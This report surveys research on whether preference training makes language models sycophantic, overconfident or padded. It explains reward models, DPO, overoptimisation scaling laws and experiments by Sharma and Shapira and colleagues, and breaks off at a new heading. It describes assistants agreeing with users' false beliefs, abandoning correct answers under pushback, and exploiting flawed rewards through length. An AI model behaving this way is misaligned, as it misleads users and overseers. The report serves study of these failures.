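# Does training on human and AI preference ratings teach language models to agree, sound confident and over-explain?

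## How preference training works and what would count as a shortcut

Preference training is a stage in building a chatbot. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, has a rater (a person or another AI model) mark the better answer in each pair, and adjusts the language model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Developers use the method because it turns a program that continues text into one whose replies people want to read.

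Researchers have also been suspicious of the method for years, because a rating records what the rater liked, and a rater who cannot check every fact may like an answer for the way it is written. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, trace this suspicion to a 2022 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues and to Ajeya Cotra, who argued in 2021 that training on human judgments could produce flawed answers that appeal to evaluators. Whether this happens, for which habits, and at which point in training are separate questions, and keeping them separate requires knowing what each stage of training does.

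### From base model to assistant

Developers start with a base model, a network that has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, because some documents are lists of questions. In the next step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers to instructions, and the resulting model behaves like an assistant.

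Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT gives the model one answer to copy, whereas preference training uses a pair of answers, one better than the other. This is practical because, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right. Developers can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at each step, and these checkpoints are important later in this report.

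Commercial training follows this sequence less neatly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes teams that keep revising their preference data, safety policies and reward models, so preference training is closer to a continuing process than a single stage.

### How comparisons become a score

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. According to the chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is only better than the rejected one, and both may be wrong. Raters often mark their preference on a scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the mark to a win or loss before training, which discards how strong the preference was.

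To turn wins and losses into a score, most methods rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, which means that about 73 of 100 raters should pick A. A reward model is a network that learns to produce such scores, usually a copy of the SFT model changed to output a single number. During training, the penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the rater picked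 B, it is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and the training step narrows the gap between the two scores. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward model learns scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for truth. If raters pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 73 times in 100, the best-fitting score for the longer one is one point higher.

### How the score changes the model

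Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model as a stand-in for the rater. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

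Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from the start of training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models spread their probability over possible answers, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference. The penalty is there because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the starting model writes, so its scores are unreliable for answers that are very different.

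The exact solution to this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes answers A and B from before, which score 2 and 1, half the time each. With β at 1, the trained model writes A 73% of the time, exactly as often as raters prefer it. With β at 0.5, it writes A 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1, it writes B only about 5 times in 100,000. A moderate preference among raters can therefore become a near-invariable habit in the model, although real training runs only approximate the exact solution. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a theorem about when this kind of exaggeration raises agreement with false beliefs. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means a stronger push.

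Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and his co-authors at Stanford turned the exact solution around. If the best model follows from the score, then the score follows from the best model: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, it equals β times the logarithm of π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*), the factor by which training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only differences between scores for the same prompt, so the leftover term cancels. What remains is a penalty that a developer can compute directly from the language model and a file of preference pairs:

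$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The chosen answer is *y_w*, the rejected one is *y_l*, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the second form of the Bradley–Terry formula. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the implied chance that the chosen answer wins is 50%. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the implied chance rises to only 53% with β at 0.1, so training keeps pushing it up. The push is strongest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

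Standard DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, which other models may have written, so the model does not need to write anything during training. The model can learn any difference between the chosen and rejected answers, such as accuracy, length or a habit of opening with praise.

A language model can also compare the answers, guided by written instructions. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced this method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in 2022. The mathematics stays the same, and using a model is much cheaper than using human raters. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that the training may inherit the judging model's biases. That model has often been through preference training itself, so a preference could pass from one generation of models to the next without any person expressing it again.

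### Where the methods came from

Lambert traces modern preference training to 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs using human comparisons of short clips. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT made the sequence of SFT, reward modeling and reinforcement learning the standard way to train assistants. DPO followed in 2023. The name RLVR comes from Tülu 3, an open training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024.

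Unlike preference training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers using unit tests, a proof checker or a comparison with a known answer. A checker that looks only at the final number gives no extra reward for a confident tone. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a verifiable reward favours wrong answers, someone specified the check badly. But a preference reward that favours wrong answers may accurately reflect what raters liked.

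A reward model can also steer a chatbot's answers without further training. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot generates N answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Raising N gives the reward model more influence over what the user sees, so researchers use best-of-N as an easy way to find out which kinds of answers the reward model scores highly.

### The four suspected shortcuts

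A shortcut, in the sense that matters here, is a surface feature that raises an answer's rating without making the answer more correct. Critics have four in mind: agreement with the user, a confident tone, a complete-looking layout, and over-explanation. Suppose someone asks: "Is glass really a very slow liquid? I think that's why old church windows are thicker at the bottom." (It is not. Glass at room temperature is a solid for all practical purposes, and old panes are uneven because of how glassmakers produced them.)

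| Style | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Plain and correct | No. Glass is solid at room temperature. Old panes are uneven because of the way glassmakers made them. |
| Agreement | Yes, well spotted! Over the centuries the glass has sagged towards the bottom of the frame. |
| Confident tone | Glass is definitely a liquid. There is no doubt at all that it flows at room temperature. |
| Complete-looking | Three factors explain it. Structure: glass has no crystals. Gravity: it pulls the pane down. Time: centuries allow slow flow. Conclusion: glass is a liquid. |
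| Over-explanation | No. To see why, it helps to begin with the Romans... (four paragraphs follow on furnaces, sand and the definition of viscosity) |

The over-explained answer is correct but buries its one useful sentence. Confidence is a problem only when it doesn't match how often the model is right, a match that researchers call calibration. The complete-looking answer is short, but its headings make it seem more thorough than its reasoning is. The examples overlap, as real answers do, because the confident reply and the complete-looking one also side with the user. A study can show which feature raters reward only if it changes one and holds the others constant.

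Sycophancy is the general term for favouring what the user believes or wants to hear over what is accurate. It covers behaviours that can change independently, including deference and capitulation. In deference, the model moves towards a claim already in the prompt when it first answers, as with the church windows. In capitulation, it first gives a correct answer and then drops it because the user objects. A wrong answer that matches the user's view is not enough to show either one, because the model might have made the same error anyway. Shapira and colleagues set such errors aside, and the obvious check is to ask the same question without the user's opinion.

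### Why a taste for detail is not an error

Raters can have good reasons to prefer these features. Detail lets a reader check an answer or act on it. A clear layout saves time, and a courteous correction is easier to accept than a curt one. Lambert defends style as part of what makes information useful. Deferring to the user can also be right, because people have information about their own work and lives that a model lacks. Sharma and colleagues describe when a model should defer as a nuanced question.

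Preference training does harm when the reward for an answer's manner outweighs the reward for its substance. This can happen even if correctness is worth more than any other single feature. A reward model might, for example, add 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for agreement, 0.4 for a firm tone and 0.3 for a tidy layout. A wrong answer with the last three features would score 1.2, while a correct answer with none of them would score 1.0. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer would have a 55% chance of being preferred. In addition, a language model that does not know the answer can get the point for correctness only by luck, but it can still get the points for agreement, tone and layout.

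### The charge as four claims

"Preference training teaches chatbots to flatter" sounds like one claim. It is better to treat it as a chain of four:

1. Raters favour the feature when two answers are equally accurate.
2. The reward absorbs that taste.
3. Training on the reward strengthens the behaviour.
4. The behaviour was not already there before preference training began.

A bias at one stage of preference training may not appear at the others. Raters may seem to reward agreement when the agreeing answers in a dataset were just better written. A reward model can miss a preference that its raters have, or learn one that they lack. For instance, it may treat length as a sign of quality because good answers in its training data tended to be long. DPO has no separate reward model, so the question there is what pattern the preference pairs contain. Even a biased reward may change the language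 model's behavior little, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the change or because the same reward favors accuracy more strongly.

A model may already tend to agree with users before preference training. Base models learn from text in which people often agree with one another, and SFT examples may show an assistant that never contradicts anyone. If, hypothetically, a model sided with mistaken users 40% of the time after SFT and 60% after preference training, then preference training strengthened an existing habit. Researchers disagree about which stage contributes most to the habit in small open models.

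Each claim also needs different evidence. To learn what raters like, researchers can show them pairs of equally accurate answers, and a reward model can score the same pairs. Testing whether preference training strengthens a behaviour requires comparing the same model before and after that training. To find out whether the behaviour was already there, researchers also have to measure the base model and the SFT checkpoint, but outsiders don't have access to either for most commercial chatbots.

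### What small open models can and cannot show

Small open models are useful for studying this question mainly because outsiders can examine how they were trained. "Small" here means at most about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Families such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM, from Hugging Face, have public training recipes. Outsiders can test the copies saved at successive stages, search the training data for a suspected pattern, and repeat a stage with altered preference pairs. These tests are much closer to a controlled experiment than questioning a finished product is.

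Despite the phrase "human feedback", open models are seldom trained on preferences collected directly from people. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Human comparisons are expensive, so many teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. An experiment on an open model may therefore measure an AI judge's preferences more than people's.

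Model size is another limit. A small model has learned fewer facts, so it may agree with a mistaken user because it lacks a reliable answer, where a larger model would have the information to correct them. But a larger model may also be better at learning what its raters like, so it is not obvious in advance which would agree more. The leading companies do not publish enough about their training methods to settle this by comparing them. Even the balance between human and AI preference data in their latest models is unknown outside those companies.

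## What theory predicts about optimising a flawed reward

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Shapira and colleagues analysed mathematically when a preference among raters becomes a habit in the model. They concluded that preference training can raise or lower agreement with false beliefs, depending on which answers score well and on what the model was inclined to write before training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, gives the same reading, that the direction of the effect depends on bias in the comparison data and that RLHF does not always increase agreement.

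Shapira and colleagues analyse only prompts that carry a false belief, either stated outright or implied by the wording of the question. Each answer either endorses that belief or does not, and they define a model's sycophancy as the average probability that it endorses the belief. Because a prompt can be a whole conversation, the definition covers capitulation as well as deference. It excludes tone and padding, but their first theorem holds for any measurable feature of an answer, so it could be applied to length instead of agreement.

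### How a reward shifts agreement

The analysis begins from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, which in their notation is:

$$\pi_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here π₀ is the model before preference training, usually an SFT checkpoint, and Z is the rescaling constant. Shapira and colleagues call π₀ the base policy, which is not the same as a base model. Their β is the optimisation pressure, the inverse of the penalty strength that β stands for in DPO, so a DPO setting of 0.1 corresponds to a pressure of 10.

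Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it does not. A few lines of algebra then give the change in the rate of agreement:

$$P_\beta(A=1)-P_0(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\,e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

The covariance runs over the answers that the starting model would write. It is positive when agreeing answers carry more than the average weight e^(βr), and training then makes agreement more common. If correcting answers carry more weight, training makes agreement rarer. Since A takes only two values, the expression splits into parts that are easier to read:

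$$P_\beta(A=1)-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *p* is the starting rate of agreement, *m*₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average among correcting ones. Agreement rises if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀ and falls if it is smaller. The size of the change depends partly on *p*(1−*p*), which is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and nearly zero for one that almost never agrees. Under weak pressure, the direction depends on which group of answers has the higher average reward.

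Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, and agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction. At β = 2, *m*₁ = e¹ ≈ 2.72, *m*₀ = 1, *p*(1−*p*) = 0.21 and Z ≈ 1.52. The change is 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52 ≈ 0.24, so agreement rises to 54%. The same calculation gives the other entries below.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 54% | 76% |
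| 1% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 6.9% |

So a model that is sure of the fact barely changes its answer under moderate pressure, even though the reward favours agreement by the same amount. If small models are unsure on more questions, the same bias should harm them more. Being sure protects a model only up to a point, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor wherever they start. At β = 10, the 1% in the table would become 60%, though how strong that pressure is depends on the scale of the reward.

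Average rewards are a safe guide to whether agreement will rise or fall only when the pressure is weak, because under strong pressure the exponential gives most of the weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose that on some prompt every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3. Agreement then has the higher average, 1 against 0.15. If it starts at 30% of answers, it rises to 37% at β = 1, but at β = 2 the rare excellent corrections dominate and it falls to 13%. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering answers could make agreement rise under strong pressure even if its average reward were lower.

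Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question, so that U is close to 1 for the best answers. The change in agreement is then

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\,U^{N-1}\right)$$

The best-of-N formula describes the selection exactly as long as no two answers tie, whereas the training formula describes an ideal that algorithms only approach. Best-of-N selection also depends only on how the reward ranks the answers. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correcting one, the winner corrects the user only when all N answers do. Agreement then rises from 30% with one answer to 51% with two, 76% with four and 94% with eight. Best-of-N can therefore reveal a tiny bias in the reward, but it is a poor guide to how much training on that reward would change the model.

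### From raters' choices to the reward

Only some of the comparisons behind a reward carry information about agreement. If raters compare two agreeing answers, their choice shows which of the two they like better and nothing about whether they like agreement. What matters is the mixed pair, in which an agreeing answer *y*₁ meets a correcting answer *y*₀. Shapira and colleagues summarise the mixed pairs for a prompt in one statistic, the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins:

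$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data, B equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. The gap of 0.5 in the worked example corresponds to raters picking the agreeing answer about 62% of the time, a modest majority. B can be positive both for a user who thinks a policy is a disaster and for one who thinks it is a triumph, so balancing the opinions in a dataset does not remove the bias.

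The average log-odds can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose that in nine mixed pairs out of ten the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time, and in the tenth, perhaps because it is dangerously wrong, it wins 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But each of the nine pairs adds 0.41 to the sum of log-odds and the tenth subtracts 4.60, so the average, B, is about −0.09 and weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible for any win rate short of 100%. In practice it seems confined to narrow majorities. If 95% of agreeing answers each won 95% of the time, the other 5% would have to lose at odds of more than a trillion trillion to one for B to be negative, and no set of ratings could record so extreme a preference.

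Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Raters can, for instance, prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which no set of scores reproduces. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is positive, at about 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model still scores correcting answers slightly higher on average. They also show that the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1−δ)), where ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, a B above 0.22, or roughly a 56% preference, guarantees a tilt towards agreement.

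### What the reward models did

These theorems do not show how often real reward models are biased towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested three public ones, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The prompts came from SycophancyEval, a set of factual questions with a user's opinion attached. In some, the user suggests an answer but admits being unsure. In others, the user disputes the model's first reply and asks whether it is sure.

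The model generated 128 answers to each prompt, 64 under a hidden instruction to support the user and 64 under a hidden instruction to put accuracy first. When a user who thought muscle turns into fat without exercise asked whether this was true, the model replied "you're basically right" under the first instruction and corrected the mistake under the second. The reward models then scored all the answers.

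On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was a little higher when the user disputed an earlier reply, and it was similar for all three reward models despite their different sizes. On the other 60 to 70% of prompts, the correcting answers scored higher on average, and the theory predicts that optimisation makes the model less sycophantic on those prompts.

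To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by tilt and applied best-of-N selection to a different model, an SFT checkpoint of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts tilted towards agreement and fell with N on the rest. The test is not fully independent, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. The main finding is that a tilt measured on one model's instructed answers carries over to answers that another model writes without those instructions.

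Shapira and colleagues also compared the SFT checkpoint with an existing version trained with reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts. This can happen even when the reward favours correction on most prompts. For example, a model might start at 30% agreement on 35% of prompts, where the reward favours agreement by 0.5, and at 2% on the other 65%, where the reward favours correction by 0.5. At β = 2, sycophancy falls on most prompts, but the overall rate rises from 12% to 19% because the rate on those prompts was already too low to fall much. It is unknown whether this explains the Llama result. Shapira and colleagues had not trained that checkpoint against the reward models they measured, so its higher rate cannot be attributed to the tilt they found.

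They acknowledge that the 30 to 40% figure does not control for length or sentiment. An instruction to support the user may make the answer warmer, firmer or longer as well as changing its verdict, so part of the tilt could reflect style rather than agreement. Some prompts also contain no factual error, such as a sample that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### Why raters might favour agreement

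The theory assumes that raters are biased. Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for this bias. A rater may pick the answer that seems kinder to the user, even when the rater knows the user is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and pick the answer that looks true.

If the second explanation matters much, it should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as when chatbot users click a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling. They conjecture, but have not tested, that it produces more sycophantic rewards and models than labelling by independent raters. Using independent raters would not remove a misconception that most people share, and those raters could still reward kindness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a proposal for auditing preference data, adds that shared working conditions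 can push many raters in the same direction. Developers often check label quality by measuring how well raters agree, which does not detect a bias that all the raters share.

Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports replacing human ratings with written rules or oversight by other models. It does so only if the replacement doesn't share the human raters' bias, because their theorems apply to comparisons from any source.

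### A penalty that cancels the tilt

If the problem is extra reward for agreement, a developer could subtract it. To work out how much to subtract, Shapira and colleagues require that the trained model agree with false beliefs in prompts no more often than the starting model did. Among the models that meet this requirement, they look for the one closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. The solution is ordinary RLHF with a corrected reward, *r* − λA, where A indicates agreement with the false belief and λ is the fixed deduction for it.

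The size of λ follows from the earlier formulas. The deduction shrinks the weight of every agreeing answer by the factor e^(−βλ), so the new rate of agreement is

$$\frac{p\,e^{-\beta\lambda}m_1}{p\,e^{-\beta\lambda}m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Setting this equal to *p* requires e^(−βλ)*m*₁ = *m*₀, which gives

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with a gap of 0.5, the right deduction λ is exactly 0.5. When rewards vary within each group, λ depends on the pressure β. For the prompt with rare excellent corrections, it is 0.33 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2, where ordinary training already reduces agreement. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer by the same amount, so the ranking within each group stays the same, and a clear agreeing answer still beats a muddled one. Only the split between the two groups changes, which is why this is the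 smallest correction that works.

The penalty is harder to apply than to derive. The developer needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement by selective framing, and a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also applies only where the user is wrong, so someone has to identify those prompts. Because a separate λ for each prompt would be impractical, Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ for the whole set, which is close to penalties other researchers had already tried. They did not train a model with their own version. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only hold sycophancy at its level before preference training.

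The theorems also make the idealised assumptions that the reward model has unlimited data and capacity and that training reaches the exact optimum separately for every prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from one kind of question can change its answers to another, and sycophancy might increase even if no pairs favour agreement.

### When the reward model is wrong about the raters

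A reward model trained on limited data also makes mistakes of its own. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a developer optimises too hard against such a model. Asking people to judge answers at every step would have been expensive, so the three OpenAI researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

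The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Gao and colleagues write α and β for the fitted constants *a* and *b*, but their β is unrelated to either β above. The constant *a* describes the early gain and *b* the later damage. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N, which grows very slowly with N. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.25, the gold score would peak at *d* = 2, or about 150 draws, and return to its starting level at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results with at most 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

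Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings.

They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to associate length with quality keeps rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. In other experiments with a similar set-up, they had seen models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Models can therefore learn to over-explain even if no rater prefers padded answers.

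This is a different problem from the one Shapira and colleagues analyse. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model is right by definition. If it rewarded flattery, a model that learned to flatter would count as a success, and the curve would show no decline. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they measured the gap between the reward model and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people really want.

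*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the curves to training without a reward model. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these curves.

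Gao and colleagues found that language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by about the same amount. Under DPO, however, Rafailov and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest held up better. Length also explained more of what the smallest model had learned to favour. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity relies on the simplest feature. They tested summarisation, not agreement, but their hypothesis is a reason to be careful about applying results from very small models to large ones.

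Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled in the role of data, for which the 2022 study had found no clean rule. They derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. They checked the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using both best-of-N and the exponential reweighting that Shapira and colleagues study. The square root of log M fitted the peak scores closely, although for the smallest proxy plain log M did about as well.

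By the formula alone, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling, as measured by the gold model, by only about 40%. More comparisons bring a reward model closer to whatever its raters prefer, so if they prefer agreement, it will learn that preference more accurately too.

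## What human raters reward when they compare answers

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour an answer that agrees with a mistaken user out of kindness or because of shared misconceptions. Raters may also have no view on the fact and no way to check it, and so go by how convincing the answer looks. The distinction matters because tactful raters need different instructions, while mistaken raters need the right answer. Most studies of raters were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

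### Agreement in a standard set of comparisons

Much of the later work builds on a study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. They first tested five assistants in use in 2023 (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2). In four tests, all five adjusted their answers to suit the user. They gave warmer feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Their accuracy fell, by up to 27% for Llama 2, when the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure. When the user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the mistake in their analysis, although each could identify the real poet when asked.

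The fourth test checked whether assistants would give in when the user answered their first reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. All these assistants had been trained on human feedback. Without versions that lacked this training for comparison, the tests could not show that the feedback caused the behavior.

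The researchers therefore turned to the ratings themselves. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had used in its own training. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, more authoritative or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature was worth to raters:

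$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma\!\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i\right)$$

Here φ is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in hidden scores split into one term per feature. On held-out pairs, the regression predicted the human choice 71.3% of the time. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data was right about 72% of the time, so the features seem to miss little that a reward model can find.

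Even the most influential features raised an answer's chance of being preferred only from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, but in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted raters' choices better. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances.

These estimates hold all other features equal, but an answer that endorses a user's false belief gains on matching the user and loses on truthfulness. Whether raters favor it therefore depends on the difference between the two weights. An effect of 6 points corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. If, for illustration, truthfulness had a weight of 0.20, the agreeing answer would win 51% of the time, and if the two weights were swapped, it would win 49%. The regression is good evidence that this dataset rewards agreement, but much weaker evidence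 that it rewards agreement with falsehoods, which is the quantity in Shapira and colleagues' theorems.

The feature also covers more than flattery. If a user says they are vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas, a vegetarian recipe appropriately matches their preference.

### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

To test agreement against truth, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the claim that vaccines are dangerous, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when seen from space. For each misconception, a model instructed to deceive wrote 4,096 paragraphs defending it, and the researchers used a reward model to pick the best one. The first model also wrote a paragraph refuting the misconception.

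Five crowd workers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 judgments. None of them was the user who held the belief, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 also usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false paragraph higher 45% of the time.

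In the same experiment, the reward model preferred the false paragraph 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me." A bare denial gives the user no explanation, so much of that 95% may reflect a preference for some explanation over none. The comparison with the full correction is fairer, but even there the falsehood had a large advantage because it was selected as the best of thousands. Ordinary preference data contains few falsehoods of that quality. The experiment is better read as a warning about how raters would cope with a very persuasive and dishonest model than as an estimate of how often they reward errors today. Sharma and colleagues also concede that a few of the 266 "misconceptions" may be true.

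### Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model

Anthropic trained the Claude 2 reward model partly on the comparisons in the regression, with AI judgments added for harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues measured how three forms of sycophancy changed as they optimised more strongly against this reward model: giving biased feedback, agreeing with the user's opinion on a factual question, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

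The results were mixed. Best-of-N selection from up to 32 answers by a version of Claude 1.3 reduced both wrong attributions and siding with the user on factual questions. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and wrong attributions became more common, but siding with the user did not show the same rise. In a 52-billion-parameter assistant that Anthropic had trained against a different reward model, biased feedback and siding with the user rose, and wrong attributions showed no clear trend.

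Only biased feedback increased in both training runs. It is also the form of agreement that reduces accuracy least, since there is often no correct answer to how good a poem is. This fits the idea that truthfulness and agreement compete in the reward, though three measures and two models are weak evidence for it. The wrong attributions are harder to explain, because selecting answers with the reward model made them rarer, while training with the same reward model made them more common. The selection and the training used different starting models and prompts, and either difference could explain the result.

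Sharma and colleagues then began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for honest answers and the assistant agreed to ignore the user's mistakes. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic answers. This suggests that it could already favour the more honest answer, but its ordinary scores gave honesty too little weight. The gap was widest on the hardest misconceptions. When choosing the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the ordinary reward model picked a sycophantic one for about 75% of those misconceptions. A perfect judge would have had to pick one for about 25%.

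These findings concern how reinforcement learning changes a model that was already sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed to the sycophancy.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

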